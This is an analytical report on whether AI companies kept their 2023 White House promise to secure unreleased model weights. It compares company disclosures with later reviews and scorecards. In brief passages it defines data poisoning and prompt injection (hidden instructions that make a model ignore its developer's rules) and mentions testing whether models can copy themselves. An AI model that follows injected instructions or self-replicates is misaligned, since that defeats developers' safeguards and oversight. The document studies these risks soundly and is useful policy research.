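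According to the roadmap, Anthropic also delayed the first phase of its long-term security research from May to September 2026 so that staff could work on the more ordinary improvements first. It had also become skeptical that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. RAND requires such networks at SL5, and in 2025 Anthropic had described its limits on outgoing data as a step toward them. Putting the ordinary improvements first may well be sensible, but it delays the strongest form of protection.

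Anthropic now gives more detail in its regular risk reports. One published in early 2026 has an appendix on the security of the company's model weights, including a section on notable controls.

### OpenAI

OpenAI described its security policies for the UK's AI safety summit in October 2023 and published an account of its research infrastructure in 2024. An outside review by Wang and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much its publications had established. They searched the companies' own documents up to December 31, 2024, and compared them with the wording of the promise. They found enough evidence to credit OpenAI with keeping weights in a suitably secure environment and limiting access to relevant staff, but not enough to credit it with an insider-threat detection program.

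The first two can therefore count as controls in place, on OpenAI's word. But each result is only a yes or no, so it doesn't show how many people had access or which attackers the environment could withstand. The missing credit for the insider program is even weaker evidence, because a company could run a good program without disclosing it. Wang and colleagues recognized that security concerns might lead companies to do so.

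In May 2024, OpenAI published six proposals for securing advanced AI. They were directions for research, not controls that the company had in place or had scheduled.

In 2025, OpenAI reportedly tightened access to sensitive work inside the company. If so, it had decided that its earlier access was too broad. That alone would not mean it had broken the promise, because each company decides which jobs require access. The reports came too late to affect the review, which excluded press coverage and leaks anyway.

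### Google

Google's *Fulfilling the Voluntary Industry Commitments on AI* is undated, but it refers to the White House event "in July", so it probably comes from the second half of 2023. Google reported progress on each of the eight commitments. It answered the third, on protecting weights, together with the fourth, on rewarding outsiders who report vulnerabilities. The White House had also grouped these two under security, but the combined answer makes it hard to tell what Google had done to protect weights.

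Google began by saying that it was prioritizing safeguards for "proprietary and unreleased models". This mostly repeats the promise, and Wang and colleagues later quoted the sentence as an example of a general statement that came without proof. The specific items that followed were these:

| What Google reported | What it contributes to protecting weights |
|---|---|
| A general framework for secure AI | Advice that any organization can follow, with no account of Google's own controls |
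| Open-source tools for the security of models, and internal standards and technical controls for their provenance, confidentiality and integrity | A planned control, because Google was still "developing" them |
| Wider bug bounties that include AI systems, and over $12 million in rewards the year before | Indirect, if someone reports a flaw before a thief can use it |
| Participation in a government contest, with $20 million in rewards, to find and fix software flaws with AI | None directly |

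Only the second item deals with the confidentiality of models, which means that unauthorized people can't read them. This is the part that concerns theft. Provenance (knowing where a model came from) and integrity (knowing that nobody has altered it) also matter for security, but someone can steal a model without changing it or hiding its origin. Google was still developing the controls, so it had reported no finished control on access to weights. None of the items mentions insiders.

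The $12 million is also weak evidence about AI. Google had paid it the previous year, apparently before making the promise, to people who tested its products for vulnerabilities.

Google was more specific in March 2024, when it answered questions about openly available models from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US government agency. Google's *Response to Request for Comment* (2024) says that the company develops, trains and stores its models within its own infrastructure, with support from central security teams. Google was describing an existing arrangement, which is significant because many other developers rely on a cloud company to host their models. The statement doesn't establish who inside Google can access the weights.

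Google also said security has to start early, because testing a model carefully before launch or giving access to a few users at a time does not help if someone has already taken the weights. Google expected more attempts to steal models as they became more powerful.

Eight months after signing, Google was still "in the process of developing" a framework for the cybersecurity of its most advanced models. Google would assign a model to a risk category based on its expected performance, monitor its performance during training, and apply suitable protections afterwards. The rules would cover access to the weights, their use and their distribution. A committee of experts would decide when to change a model's category or relax its protections. This plan comes much closer to the promise than a bug bounty does.

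The response also includes large figures that are not about model weights. For example, Google says its security systems block more than 100 million phishing attempts a day and protect four billion devices from risky websites.

Google also used "release" in both senses that make the White House text ambiguous. It described Gemini as a closed model that it had released, but a few pages later wrote about protecting weights against "unauthorized release".

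Google has since published a Frontier Safety Framework, which names target security levels for models with certain capabilities. A target is evidence that a control is in place only if Google also states that a particular model has that protection.

Google's limited disclosure doesn't mean that its security was worse than Anthropic's. In July 2023, when Anthropic was still introducing two-party control, it wrote that major technology companies already used the practice widely. Wang and colleagues reviewed what Google had published up to the end of 2024 and credited it with limiting access to weights, but not with having an insider threat program or a suitably secure environment.

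### The four duties compared

In the table below, "in place" means that the company says the control is working, whether or not an outsider has confirmed it. The entries for OpenAI are based on the review of its publications up to the end of 2024, and that review had no separate test for the first duty.

| Duty | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat weights as core intellectual property | Promised again in its 2023 policy | No separate test | General statement that it prioritizes safeguards for unreleased models (2023) |
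| Limit access to those who need it | In place: two-party control with temporary access (2025) | In place | Planned: framework governing access to weights (2024), though the review credited Google with limiting access |
| Run an insider-threat detection program | In place: monitoring and automated alerts (2025). Planned: AI-checked records of development work (by January 2027) | Not enough public evidence | No mention in its progress report (2023) |
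| Keep weights in a secure environment | In place: approved software only, and preliminary limits on outgoing data (2025) | In place | In place: storage in its own infrastructure (2024). Planned: controls on confidentiality (2023) |

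## What did Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and the later signatories say they did?

The promise's three sentences about weights apply to companies that rent computers to other developers, companies that give their models away, and companies that hardly train any. Most of what these signatories have written about protecting weights answers one of two requests. The first came from Britain's technology secretary, who asked leading developers to set out their safety policies before a summit on AI. They did so on October 27, 2023, according to the UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. One of the nine topics was security, including the security of model weights. The second request came from the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, which asked signatories in December 2024 to report their progress on each numbered commitment and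 later published the replies.

### Microsoft

In 2023 the most valuable weights on Microsoft's computers probably belonged to OpenAI. In its summit statement, Microsoft (2023) said that OpenAI provided the frontier models in Microsoft's products and was developing new ones on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft said only that it "may" train highly capable models of its own. It told readers to combine its statement with OpenAI's for a full account of how the two companies handled frontier models.

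Microsoft wrote one sentence specifically about protecting weights. It said it encrypts them at rest and in transit between machines "where applicable", and applies stricter controls where the risk is higher, for example to highly capable models. Microsoft did not claim to encrypt the weights in use, and it didn't explain what the stricter controls were or which copies of the weights fell outside "where applicable".

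The rest of Microsoft's answer concerned its AI systems and cloud in general. Microsoft said it controlled access to its AI environments, monitored them for external and internal threats, and tested them with simulated attacks. It also said it let staff into data centers only for an approved business reason and for a limited time, and searched access records for anomalies. These statements relate to access, insiders and a secure environment, three of the four duties in the promise. But data center entry rules do little to stop someone from copying a file over the network, and Microsoft gave no comparable detail about who could open the weights.

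Microsoft also said that since the White House meeting in July, it had connected its rules on responsible AI to its Security Development Lifecycle, the process that all its products must follow to find and fix security weaknesses. This improved governance but didn't add a new control on weights. Microsoft may have thought its existing controls already met the promise, which would be plausible for a company with decades of experience in security. Still, readers couldn't identify any change the promise had made to how Microsoft guarded weights.

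In its own list of commitments, Microsoft (2023) promised to follow the NIST risk management framework and to attest to customers that it did so. The framework covers AI risks in general, so an attestation would not show how many people could copy a model.

Microsoft's largest security program since then is the Secure Future Initiative, which it expanded after intrusions that came to light in 2023 and 2024. Microsoft (2024) announced the initiative's first progress report that September, with updates on culture, governance, technology and operations. It said the initiative was company-wide and would make customers more secure. Better protection for employees' accounts and the cloud should also make weights harder to steal, but the initiative is only indirect evidence that Microsoft kept its promise.

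The Brennan Center asked Microsoft about both the White House commitments and a 2024 accord on elections, but Microsoft's January 2025 reply covered only elections. It described grants, training on deepfakes and labels for authentic images. The Center had sent the request to an employee who worked on information integrity, which may explain the omission better than any gap in Microsoft's security would.

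### Amazon

Amazon had its own language models, called Titan, and also sold access to other developers' models through its cloud service, Bedrock. Amazon's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), its answer to the British request, has only one sentence about the company's own weights, which says that "logical and physical security" protects the Titan models, including their weights. Logical security means protection through software and accounts.

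The practices that Amazon then described apply to its cloud as a whole:

- People and programs get the fewest permissions their work requires, and Amazon divides sensitive duties among several people.
- Staff prove their identity with a method that resists phishing. Software gets short-lived credentials automatically, so there are fewer permanent passwords to steal.
- Amazon uses tools that reduce the need for anyone to handle data directly.
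- Monitoring tools look for insider threats, and a team of former law enforcement personnel investigates any evidence of misbehavior.

The last item is close to the "robust insider threat detection program" in the promise. Amazon gave more detail about it than Microsoft did, but described the investigators more fully than the detection they depend on.

Amazon also has a two-person rule, but it covers software rather than weights. No engineer can add code until another has inspected it. This might stop an employee from adding a program that secretly copies a model. It wouldn't stop an employee who already has permission to read the file from copying it, which Anthropic's two-party control is meant to do. Amazon was also more definite about its training data than about its weights. It said it encrypted all the training data, stored and in transit, whereas its general rule was to use encryption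 "where appropriate".

The statement also bears on what "unreleased" means in the promise. The July text listed Titan among "currently released models", although in October 2023 Amazon was still offering its Titan text models only as a limited preview for selected customers. If such a preview counted as a release, the narrow interpretation of "unreleased" would remove protection from a model very early. Amazon did not use that argument and applied its security to Titan anyway.

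By January 2025 Amazon had replaced Titan with a newer family, Nova, as its main example. Ellen Schrantz (2025), replying to the Brennan Center on Amazon's behalf, wrote that the company was continuing to invest in safety and security in line with the commitments. Her examples were adversarial testing, work with other companies, and ways of marking AI-generated content. She also mentioned private network connections and encryption for customers' data, and a certification of how Amazon manages AI. These details add nothing about Amazon's own weights, although the Center had asked for an answer to each numbered commitment.

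Amazon has since adopted a *Frontier Model Safety Framework*, which requires the team developing a model to apply appropriate safeguards once tests show that the model has crossed a threshold for dangerous capabilities. Amazon's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* submission, a voluntary report under a process that the G7 countries began, states that the company tests its Nova models in this way. If a model reaches a threshold, Amazon applies the safeguards before deploying it. This timing works better against misuse by customers than against theft, because someone could steal the weights during training. Until testing is finished, the weights depend on Amazon's ordinary security.

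### Does guarding a customer's weights count?

When a developer keeps a model on a cloud company's machines, that company's employees become potential insiders whom the developer can't vet or supervise. In October 2023 Amazon's cloud service Bedrock offered models from Anthropic, Cohere, AI21 Labs, Meta and Stability AI as well as Amazon's own. Meta had already released the weights of Llama 2, but a leak of the weights of Anthropic's Claude would have been serious.

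Amazon described several protections for its cloud customers. Tenant isolation keeps one customer out of another's systems, but doesn't by itself keep Amazon's own staff out. Customers can manage their own encryption keys, which makes stored files harder for Amazon to read. Amazon also said it doesn't access or use customers' content without their agreement, which is a rule for its employees, not a technical barrier. Amazon markets its Nitro server hardware as such a barrier, but its summit statement did not use Nitro to explain how it protected weights.

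The promise probably wasn't meant to cover any of this. The strongest argument for including it is the scope clause in the July version, which Microsoft and Amazon signed. That clause covers models more powerful than the industry frontier without specifying who made them, whereas the September version refers to models produced by the company making the commitment. Read literally, the July clause could therefore cover a new OpenAI model that Microsoft hosts on Azure. A theft from Azure would also do as much damage as a theft from OpenAI's own offices.

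But the duties seem to have been written for the owner of a model. A company must treat the weights as core intellectual property "for their business" and give them the same protection as its most valuable trade secrets. The weights a cloud company hosts are usually someone else's intellectual property. The drafters were probably thinking of developers and didn't address hosting.

Whether the promise covers hosting other developers' weights matters less when the customer is also a signatory. OpenAI promised to store and work with its unreleased weights in a secure environment, wherever that environment is. If Azure were badly protected, OpenAI would be breaking its promise by keeping weights there, whether or not Microsoft was breaking one too. Microsoft's account of Azure is therefore evidence about OpenAI's conduct as well as Microsoft's. The question matters more for developers that did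 not sign, such as AI21 Labs. If the promise excludes hosting, nobody had promised the White House anything about the AI21 weights on Amazon's servers.

### Meta

Until Meta publishes a model, the promise protects its ability to decide whether to publish. A developer that plans an open release still needs time to test the model and train it to refuse dangerous requests, and it may conclude that it shouldn't release the model. A thief who steals the weights during this period can take away that choice. Stealing the finished model a week before its release probably does little harm. The harm is greater if Meta would have kept the model private, or if the thief gets a version Meta never intended to publish. Such versions exist, because Meta's current framework provides for tests on models it has deliberately trained not to refuse requests.

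Meta also has models that it keeps to itself. For these, the promise means the same as it does for OpenAI or Anthropic.

Meta's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023) describes its security controls as already in place. Meta said that its projects ranged from open research on public data to proprietary models for consumer products, and that it secured the computers for each project according to its sensitivity. It also said that staff actively managed these environments, and that it had physical security and "a variety of insider threat detection programs" that varied with the risk. Meta didn't explain how any of these controls worked or which ones covered its best models.

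Meta switched to the future tense when it addressed the promise itself, saying it "will limit access" to unreleased frontier weights, "will have in place" a robust detection program, and will work with the weights in a suitably secure environment. Three months after signing, Meta was therefore mostly repeating the promise rather than reporting on it. In the same passage, it said the commitments reflected things it had built into its products for years. Both statements can be true if Meta regarded the controls as old and only their application to future models as new, but whether it did is unclear from the statement. Meta also limited the duties to frontier systems "as defined in the White House Commitments", whereas Anthropic had applied nearly the same words to a model already on sale.

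Meta's later frameworks tie security to how dangerous each model is. Its first framework would have halted development of its most dangerous models and strictly limited access to them to a small number of experts, according to *Meta Takes a Cautionary Approach With AI Policy Document*. *Common Elements* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that other developers' policies also promised to protect weights against increasingly sophisticated thieves as capabilities became more worrying.

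The second version, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, is undated, but it links to a Meta article from April 2025. It has three levels, which Meta assigns before it adds safeguards:

| Risk level | Protection of weights | Condition for going ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Critical: further development could substantially contribute to a catastrophe, or the model could uniquely enable one and Meta cannot reduce the risk in the planned use | Tighter access controls under senior oversight, as far as "technically feasible and commercially practicable" | Development continues only if catastrophic risks are within acceptable levels; deployment requires safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower |
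| High: deployment could substantially contribute to a catastrophe | Tighter access controls and protection against theft and tampering | Deployment requires safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower |
| Moderate or lower | Depends on how Meta plans to deploy the model | Deployment may go ahead |

Oddly, the critical level is the only one where Meta's framework qualifies its security requirements by what is feasible and commercially practicable. Meta presumably meant to acknowledge that perfect protection is impossible, but the wording also gives it the most room to limit security for its most dangerous models. The framework also no longer requires an automatic halt at this level. Meta can continue once it has completed its risk assessments and put adequate safeguards in place.

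Meta says that strictly narrowing access to the weights is "functionally incompatible" with active development because a broader team has to work with the model, a problem the White House text does not mention. Meta could therefore keep the promise's limit on access and still have many potential insider threats.

Below the high level, Meta's security depends partly on the release plan, but the company says it maintains baseline controls for the frontier models it releases, to protect their weights against theft and tampering by insiders and outsiders. It doesn't list the controls in that passage. Protecting the weights also supports Meta's other safety measures. For a model it plans to offer only as a service, Meta tests the safeguards against people who can send requests but can't retrain the model. Someone who stole the weights could retrain it, so the test results would no longer be a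 reliable guide.

In the framework, Meta also says it will publish a "preparedness report" with each new frontier release, open or closed, including an overview of how it protects the weights. It may remove trade secrets, but says it will explain the removals where it safely can. If Meta follows through, outsiders will at least be able to compare its descriptions of these protections from one model to the next.

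### Inflection

Inflection, the smallest of the July signatories, published *Our Policy on Frontier Safety* (2023) shortly before the British summit. It warned that people could easily repurpose a leaked model for malicious ends. The company said it restricted employees' access to data and code, had technical safeguards against intruders, and had started a small, invitation-only program that rewarded researchers for finding flaws. It did not say who had access to the weights. Inflection wrote that its measures were "competitive with the best standards in the field" but that it couldn't disclose all of them for security reasons, so readers had no way to judge the comparison.

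Inflection declined to comment on its progress in 2024, after its co-founder Mustafa Suleyman had left for Microsoft. In January 2025 it answered the Brennan Center more directly than its larger rivals did. In its published replies, Inflection says it encrypts its weights at rest and in transit, and that only authorized staff can handle them, under strict access controls and after additional background checks. It also says its rewards for outside researchers cover ways of extracting the weights. Staff checks help prevent insider theft but don't detect it, so these replies don't establish that Inflection had a detection program. The replies came too late to be considered by Wang and colleagues, who gave Inflection no credit for this commitment.

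### The September group and Apple

Much less is known about the eight September signatories and Apple. After the November 2024 election, FedScoop reported that only a handful of companies would comment publicly on whether they were sticking to the commitments. Wang and colleagues found too little published evidence to credit any of these nine companies with any of the three practices they tested.

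| Signatory | What it said, or what others found |
|---|---|
| Palantir | Foundation models are not a core part of its business, so it has "limited exposure" to the problem of protecting weights. It referred to its general security practices. (January 2025) |
| Stability AI | It hired its first chief information security officer in March 2024, who built a team for monitoring, incident response and other security work. It did not mention weights. (January 2025) |
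| Cohere, IBM, Nvidia | All three helped found the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group that shares security research and tools, according to Google. Wang and colleagues found no sufficient evidence about their own weights. |
| Adobe, Apple, Salesforce, Scale AI | Wang and colleagues found no sufficient evidence. |

The empty entries don't show that these companies broke the promise. Palantir's answer is reasonable, because a company that mostly helps customers use other developers' models may have few secret weights of its own, and under the September text, responsibilities differ with a company's role. Cohere has less of an excuse for silence, because it develops language models and sells access to them. It could have confirmed that it limits access to their weights without revealing anything useful to a thief.

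Stability AI's position is closer to Meta's, because it would need to protect a new model until deciding whether to publish it. Its reply shows that it had no chief information security officer for about the first six months after it signed. Someone else may have been responsible for security then, but the promise evidently didn't lead the company to fill the post immediately.

Wang and colleagues conclude that future commitments should apply to specific companies or specific layers of the supply chain. Commitments on weights would be fairly easy to tailor this way. A cloud company could promise to keep its staff away from the models it hosts. An open-weight developer could promise to protect each model, including its test versions, until it decides whether to release that model. A company that mostly uses other developers' models could promise to protect any private weights those developers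 entrust to it or, if it has none, say so.

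## How did reviewers judge progress in the first year?

The first outside review came three months after the signing. Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues compared the safety policies of six companies, all the July signatories except Inflection, with British government guidance, and Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence published the results. The guidance covered the protection of weights, though the reviewers weren't testing the White House promise itself.

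The reviewers compared the companies' policies with the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, a list of 42 recommended practices in nine categories. The government published it on the day the companies released their policies. Fifteen people scored the policies, including specialists in AI regulation, forecasting and the security of language models. Each policy got two points for a practice it met, one for a practice it might have met and none for a practice it failed to meet, for a maximum of 84. At least two people independently assigned and checked each score. The reviewers called their work a rapid review and published the spreadsheet so that readers could try different scores.

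The scorers judged what companies had written, so a company could earn full points for a control it described but had not put in place, or lose points by leaving out one it had. Anthropic, for example, lost points mainly on how it checked training data, apparently because it thought the government was asking only about users' data.

| Company | Overall score | Reviewers' comments on security |
|---|---|---|
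| Anthropic | 82% (B) | No specific comment |
| Google DeepMind | 75% (C) | No specific comment |
| Microsoft | 75% (C) | Excellent, but it could show more commitment to securing weights |
| OpenAI | 74% (C) | Slightly less good than the other companies |
| Amazon | 58% (E) | Particularly strong on the physical security of data centers |
| Meta | 48% (F) | One of the two categories where it lost the most points |

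The overall scores are a poor guide to how well a company protected its weights. Only eight of the 42 practices come under security, and together they were worth 16 points. A company could have scored zero on all eight and still reached 81%, just behind Anthropic. Only one of the eight explicitly includes weights, and it involves understanding which assets a company has, including training data and weights, and protecting them appropriately. Another covers insiders, and others cover matters such as planning for incidents and helping customers use AI products securely.

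The UK government was more specific about insider threats than the White House. It recommended that a company's board take responsibility for security and that the company screen everyone with access, including contractors, according to their role. It also recommended that companies watch for security problems, or personal problems that might affect someone's work, throughout that person's career. These recommendations would have been a better test of an insider-threat program than the word "robust", but the reviewers didn't discuss how well the companies followed them.

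The reviewers' comment on Microsoft is the most useful for judging the White House promise because it distinguishes general security from protecting weights. They suggested that Microsoft adopt mechanisms such as multi-party authorization, which includes two-party control. The suggestion is consistent with Microsoft's statement, which had only one sentence specifically about protecting weights.

Meta's low score is harder to interpret. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues connected it to the argument over open-weight releases, but the passage of guidance they quoted is about misuse after publication, not theft beforehand. The score therefore isn't good evidence that Meta guarded its unreleased weights badly. Meta had also described its controls only in general terms, which may have lowered its score whatever the scorers thought of open releases.

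No company met every practice. All six met the practice on AI safety research, which made the reviewers suspect the government had worded it too broadly. None did particularly well at sharing information with governments. This matters for weights because the UK government had suggested that companies might need to share their cybersecurity measures directly with security agencies, which could look at details too sensitive to publish.

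*Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policies*, an online commentary from that autumn, was less generous about the same policies. It judged none of them "close to adequate", although it found some much better than others. It also criticized the government for not asking for independent risk assessments.

### The "Good" rating

The most favorable judgment came on the first anniversary, in *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What's changed?* (Heikkilä, 2024). MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signatories what they had done. Six gave details, and Inflection declined to comment. Outside experts read the replies, and the magazine then gave a verdict on each commitment.

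The magazine rated progress on the weight-security commitment "Good" because all the companies said they had taken extra measures to protect their models, although there seemed to be little consensus on the best way to do it. "All" can only mean the six companies that replied. The rating didn't cover the eight companies that had signed in September, because the magazine hadn't asked them.

The measures in the article varied a good deal in how much they had to do with weights:

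| Company | Measure | Connection to weights |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Encryption of weights, and strong identity and access controls for highly capable proprietary models | Direct |
| Microsoft | Secure Future Initiative | Indirect, through better security across the company |
| Anthropic | Control over who can reach models and weights, checks on suppliers, and independent assessment of its controls | Direct |
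| OpenAI | Six security measures, including cryptographic protection for AI hardware | Direct, but OpenAI was still developing them |
| OpenAI | Grants and model access for researchers who build cyber defenses | None directly |
| Google | AI Cyber Defense Initiative, on using AI to improve cybersecurity | None directly |
| Amazon | Defenses against data poisoning and prompt injection | Little or none |

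Amazon's entry shows how easily protecting a model's behavior gets confused with protecting its weights. In data poisoning, an attacker plants misleading examples in a model's training data. In prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in text the model will read, so that it ignores its developer's rules. Companies have good reason to defend against both attacks, since either can make a model misbehave, but neither normally gives anyone a copy of the weights. Even if a company stopped both, a dishonest employee could still steal the weights.

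Google's initiative is also only indirectly related to controlling who can open a file of weights. It uses AI to help defenders find software flaws, which may eventually make Google's own servers safer. OpenAI's measures were much more relevant, since cryptographic protection that extends to the hardware could keep weights unreadable until they reach an approved chip, but these measures were still proposals for research.

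That leaves Microsoft and Anthropic as the only companies in the table with direct protections for weights that they didn't describe as future work. Even these weren't clearly new, because both companies had described similar controls in 2023. They may have improved their controls by the anniversary, but the measures in the article don't establish what changed or whether the promise caused it. None of the measures in the table is an insider-threat detection program, although the companies had explicitly promised one.

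"Good" is easier to defend as a judgment on the commitment's heading, under which companies only have to invest in safeguards. Six companies described some security work, so they had presumably spent money on it. But "good" is too generous for the duties below the heading. To support it, the article would have needed some evidence from each company about access, insiders and the environment where it kept the weights. The Cambridge reviewers' worry about the safety-research practice also applies here, because a test is probably too easy if every company that replies can pass it by mentioning extra measures.

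The rating is also hard to interpret because there was no agreed security standard. RAND's security levels were only two months old and hadn't become one, so the magazine could recognize effort but had no simple way to decide whether it was enough.

Some experts were more skeptical of the commitments as a whole. Brandie Nonnecke, who directed a technology policy lab at the University of California, warned that the companies were "essentially writing the exam by which they are evaluated", according to CITRIS's *Nonnecke weighs in on AI companies’ self-regulation*. She thought that without fuller federal legislation, the US should demand that companies follow through. Merve Hickok, a lecturer at the University of Michigan, saw some good practices in how companies treated their own products. But she said the companies were "nowhere near" where they needed to be on governance and protecting people's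 rights, Hindi (2024) reported for the university in *Hickok*.

Neither was talking specifically about weights, but Nonnecke's warning fits this commitment especially well because the commitment's wording let each company set its own standard. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University, who also read the replies, later worked with Wang and colleagues on the scorecard that gave companies an average score of only 17% on this commitment.

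### Patchy adherence

Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* appeared the same month and was much more critical. The publication, which covers AI policy, called the companies' adherence "patchy". The article's main source was Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who ran the website AI Lab Watch and had co-written the Cambridge review.

Stein-Perlman said the companies had repeatedly failed to meet commitments. OpenAI's program to reward people who report flaws excluded problems with its models, although the commitments covered them. Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, an ability the White House text specifically mentions. Meta replied that it tested whether its models could carry out cyberattacks on their own, which one could consider a step toward copying themselves.

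But Stein-Perlman also thought that most companies were technically meeting most of their commitments and that the usual problem was weak implementation. Google, Microsoft and Meta had reward programs that excluded important problems, such as ways of getting a model to ignore its safety training. He considered the commitment's wording so vague that even a program with many such exclusions "arguably complies".

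Transformer's article doesn't contradict the "Good" rating, because it did not assess weight security. Its examples came from bug bounties and testing. Anyone can read the rules of a public bug bounty and see what they exclude, but a company's list of employees with access to weights is normally private. The article does show that a signatory could technically keep a loosely worded promise while doing little of what people expected. The promise on weights is also loosely worded, so the same could have happened there, but the article doesn't establish that it did.

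The article also quoted people who doubted that the companies' own accounts were enough. Grant Fergusson of EPIC, a digital policy group, said the companies had "the trappings" of responsible development without much follow-through. He pointed out that even when companies claimed to have tested their models thoroughly, outsiders didn't know the results or exactly what the testers had looked for. Chris Painter of METR, the evaluation nonprofit, didn't think people could rely solely on voluntary testing indefinitely. He expected them to eventually need outside assessments "with teeth".

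### AI Lab Watch's security scores

Stein-Perlman had started AI Lab Watch in April 2024, without funding or the backing of an organization. He listed actions that AI companies should take to make their models safer, then scored some of the leading companies on them. He also kept a list of the companies' commitments, including those to the White House, but did not connect it to the scores. The security scores therefore did not measure whether a company had kept its promise to protect model weights.

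They were also among the grades he trusted least. When he announced the site in *Introducing AI Lab Watch*, a reader objected that Google probably had better security than OpenAI and Anthropic because it had much more experience protecting valuable assets. Stein-Perlman agreed, and replied that it was hard to assess the quality of a company's security using objective criteria and public information. He said he had put warnings about this in several places on the site, and asked for criteria that would reflect what Google did well.

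Another reader gave the example of Google, which used physical security keys when some other organizations didn't do so reliably, but wasn't sure what a good checklist would look like. A company that gives every employee a key may still let too many of them copy the weights.

Stein-Perlman later rebuilt the scorecard from scratch. In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, he wrote that he still didn't "feel great about the numbers" and saw the site mostly as a collection of information. But he thought the numbers were much better than nothing and better than any existing substitute.

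### The White House's response

The White House continued to promote the commitments. President Biden had called them "real" and "concrete" in 2023, and an executive order had since expanded their scope, according to CITRIS. Four days after the MIT Technology Review article appeared, the administration announced that Apple had signed the commitments and described them as cornerstones of responsible AI innovation. Companies also supported them, and Shannon Kellogg, Amazon's vice president of public policy, said they had become a foundation for work with policymakers and governments around the world.

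The Apple announcement also reported progress by government agencies, which had deadlines under the executive order. It contained no comparable account of the companies' progress and no judgment on whether any of the first 15 signatories had secured its model weights.

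## Why did a later scorecard give this promise the lowest mark?

In October 2025, Wang and colleagues published a scorecard that ranked the weight-security commitment last of the eight. The 16 signatories averaged 17% on it, compared with 52% across all eight. Fifteen months earlier, MIT Technology Review had rated the same commitment "Good". The scorecard's evidence stops at the end of 2024, only five months after the magazine's article, so the companies had little time to get worse. The two reviews differ mainly in which companies they covered, what evidence they accepted and how much of it they required.

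### How the scoring worked

Wang and colleagues turned the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each a yes-or-no test taken from the White House wording. Three of the tests concern weights:

- Does the company have cybersecurity practices for model weights?
- Does it have an insider-threat detection program?
- Does it limit access to weights to the staff who need it?

A company met an indicator if its own publications showed that it did what the commitment required. It failed if those publications were too vague or if the scorers found none. The scorers ignored leaks, press reports and outside analyses. They considered this fairer because each company could then control its score by deciding what to publish.

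The scorers first collected each company's main blog posts, technical reports and policies. Then, for each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator, they asked Perplexity, an AI search service, what the company had done since the start of 2023 that might meet the indicator, and read the pages it linked to. They reviewed hundreds of documents but did not think they had found everything, partly because companies take pages down or put them in parts of their websites that are hard to find.

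Two of the four authors scored every combination separately. They agreed on 363 of the 480, or 75.6%, and all four discussed the rest. The paper calls this substantial agreement, but two people marking at random would have agreed about half the time, since about half of the final marks were positive. The 75.6% rate is roughly midway between that and perfect agreement. The authors attribute much of the disagreement to the commitments' vague wording. The figure covers all 30 indicators, so the scorers may have disagreed more or less often about weights.

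### Which companies earned marks

Five companies earned marks on the evidence, and Palantir received three by default. The table includes the main reasons the scorers gave.

| Company (model or product scored) | Cybersecurity practices | Insider-threat detection | Restricted access | Marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (o1) | Met: secure research environments that protect weights | Not met: no evidence found | Met: an internal service, AccessManager, controls access to sensitive resources, including weights | 2 |
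| Microsoft (Phi-4) | Met: security controls specific to models | Not met: no such program described for Phi or its AI services | Met: access controls on its AI technology, and logs of requests to spot anomalies | 2 |
| Anthropic (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | Met | Met: an insider risk program in its security standard | Not met | 2 |
| Google (Gemini 1.0) | Not met: no information on securing weights while training Gemini | Not met: no clear sign of a program covering Gemini | Met: only staff with a business need get access | 1 |
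| Amazon (Nova) | Met | Not met | Not met | 1 |
| Palantir (AIP, a software platform) | Met by default | Met by default | Met by default | 3 |

It is surprising that Anthropic received no mark for access, since it had proposed two-party control in July 2023. But its October 2024 list of controls didn't make clear whether two-party control was in operation, so withholding the mark is defensible if the scorers wanted proof.

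The scorers seem to have been less strict about insider threats. They credited Anthropic for the insider risk program in its security standard, although that standard mostly set out requirements rather than describing controls already in place. Meta got no credit because, in the scorers' view, it had only stated an intention to detect insider threats, but its October 2023 statement also described programs for this as already in place. Amazon got no credit either, although it had described how it monitored and investigated insiders.

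The access marks have a similar problem. Wang and colleagues credited Google by citing a document about how it protects its production services, a much broader subject than weights. Cohere had stated that only employees whose role requires it can reach its cloud infrastructure and other sensitive tools, but they refused it the mark on the grounds that securing infrastructure is not equivalent to securing weights. Inflection did not get the mark either, because it had mentioned limits on access to data and code but not to weights. The explanation for Meta's access mark repeats the one for insider detection, so it is unclear why Meta failed the access test.

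The scorers may also have missed some evidence. They cited no document when they marked Google down on cybersecurity. Google's March 2024 description of where it trains and stores its models might have counted, though it may still have been too general. When they denied OpenAI the mark for insider threats, they wrote that they had found no evidence, but cited a 2024 article headlined "OpenAI is Hiring Someone to Investigate its Own Employees". Their rules barred them from counting press coverage, but the headline suggests that OpenAI was at least recruiting for this kind of work.

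These doubtful cases could change individual scores, but they alone would not lift the commitment out of last place. If Amazon and Meta had received the insider mark, Cohere and Inflection the access mark, and Google the cybersecurity mark, the companies together would have met 13 of the 48 tests on evidence, or 27.1%. The next-lowest commitment, on rewarding outsiders who report vulnerabilities, averaged 34.4%.

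### Is the average 17% or 22.9%?

The paper has two versions, which give different averages for weight security. The longer version, which includes the scorers' notes on every company, gives 17% in the abstract and 16.7% in the results. The version in the conference proceedings gives 17% in the abstract but 22.9% in the results.

With three indicators for each of 16 companies, 48 marks were possible. Eight marks out of 48 is 16.7%, and 11 is 22.9%. According to the text of both versions, 11 companies scored zero and none got full marks. The other five could have earned at most two marks each, or ten in total, so 11 marks would be impossible.

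The discrepancy comes from Palantir's score. In the notes, the scorers gave Palantir all three marks because, to their knowledge, it was not a frontier model developer. Those marks raise the total from eight to 11. With them included, ten companies scored zero and one got full marks, which contradicts the text. In the longer version, the charts give Palantir zero on all three indicators, although the notes give it three ticks.

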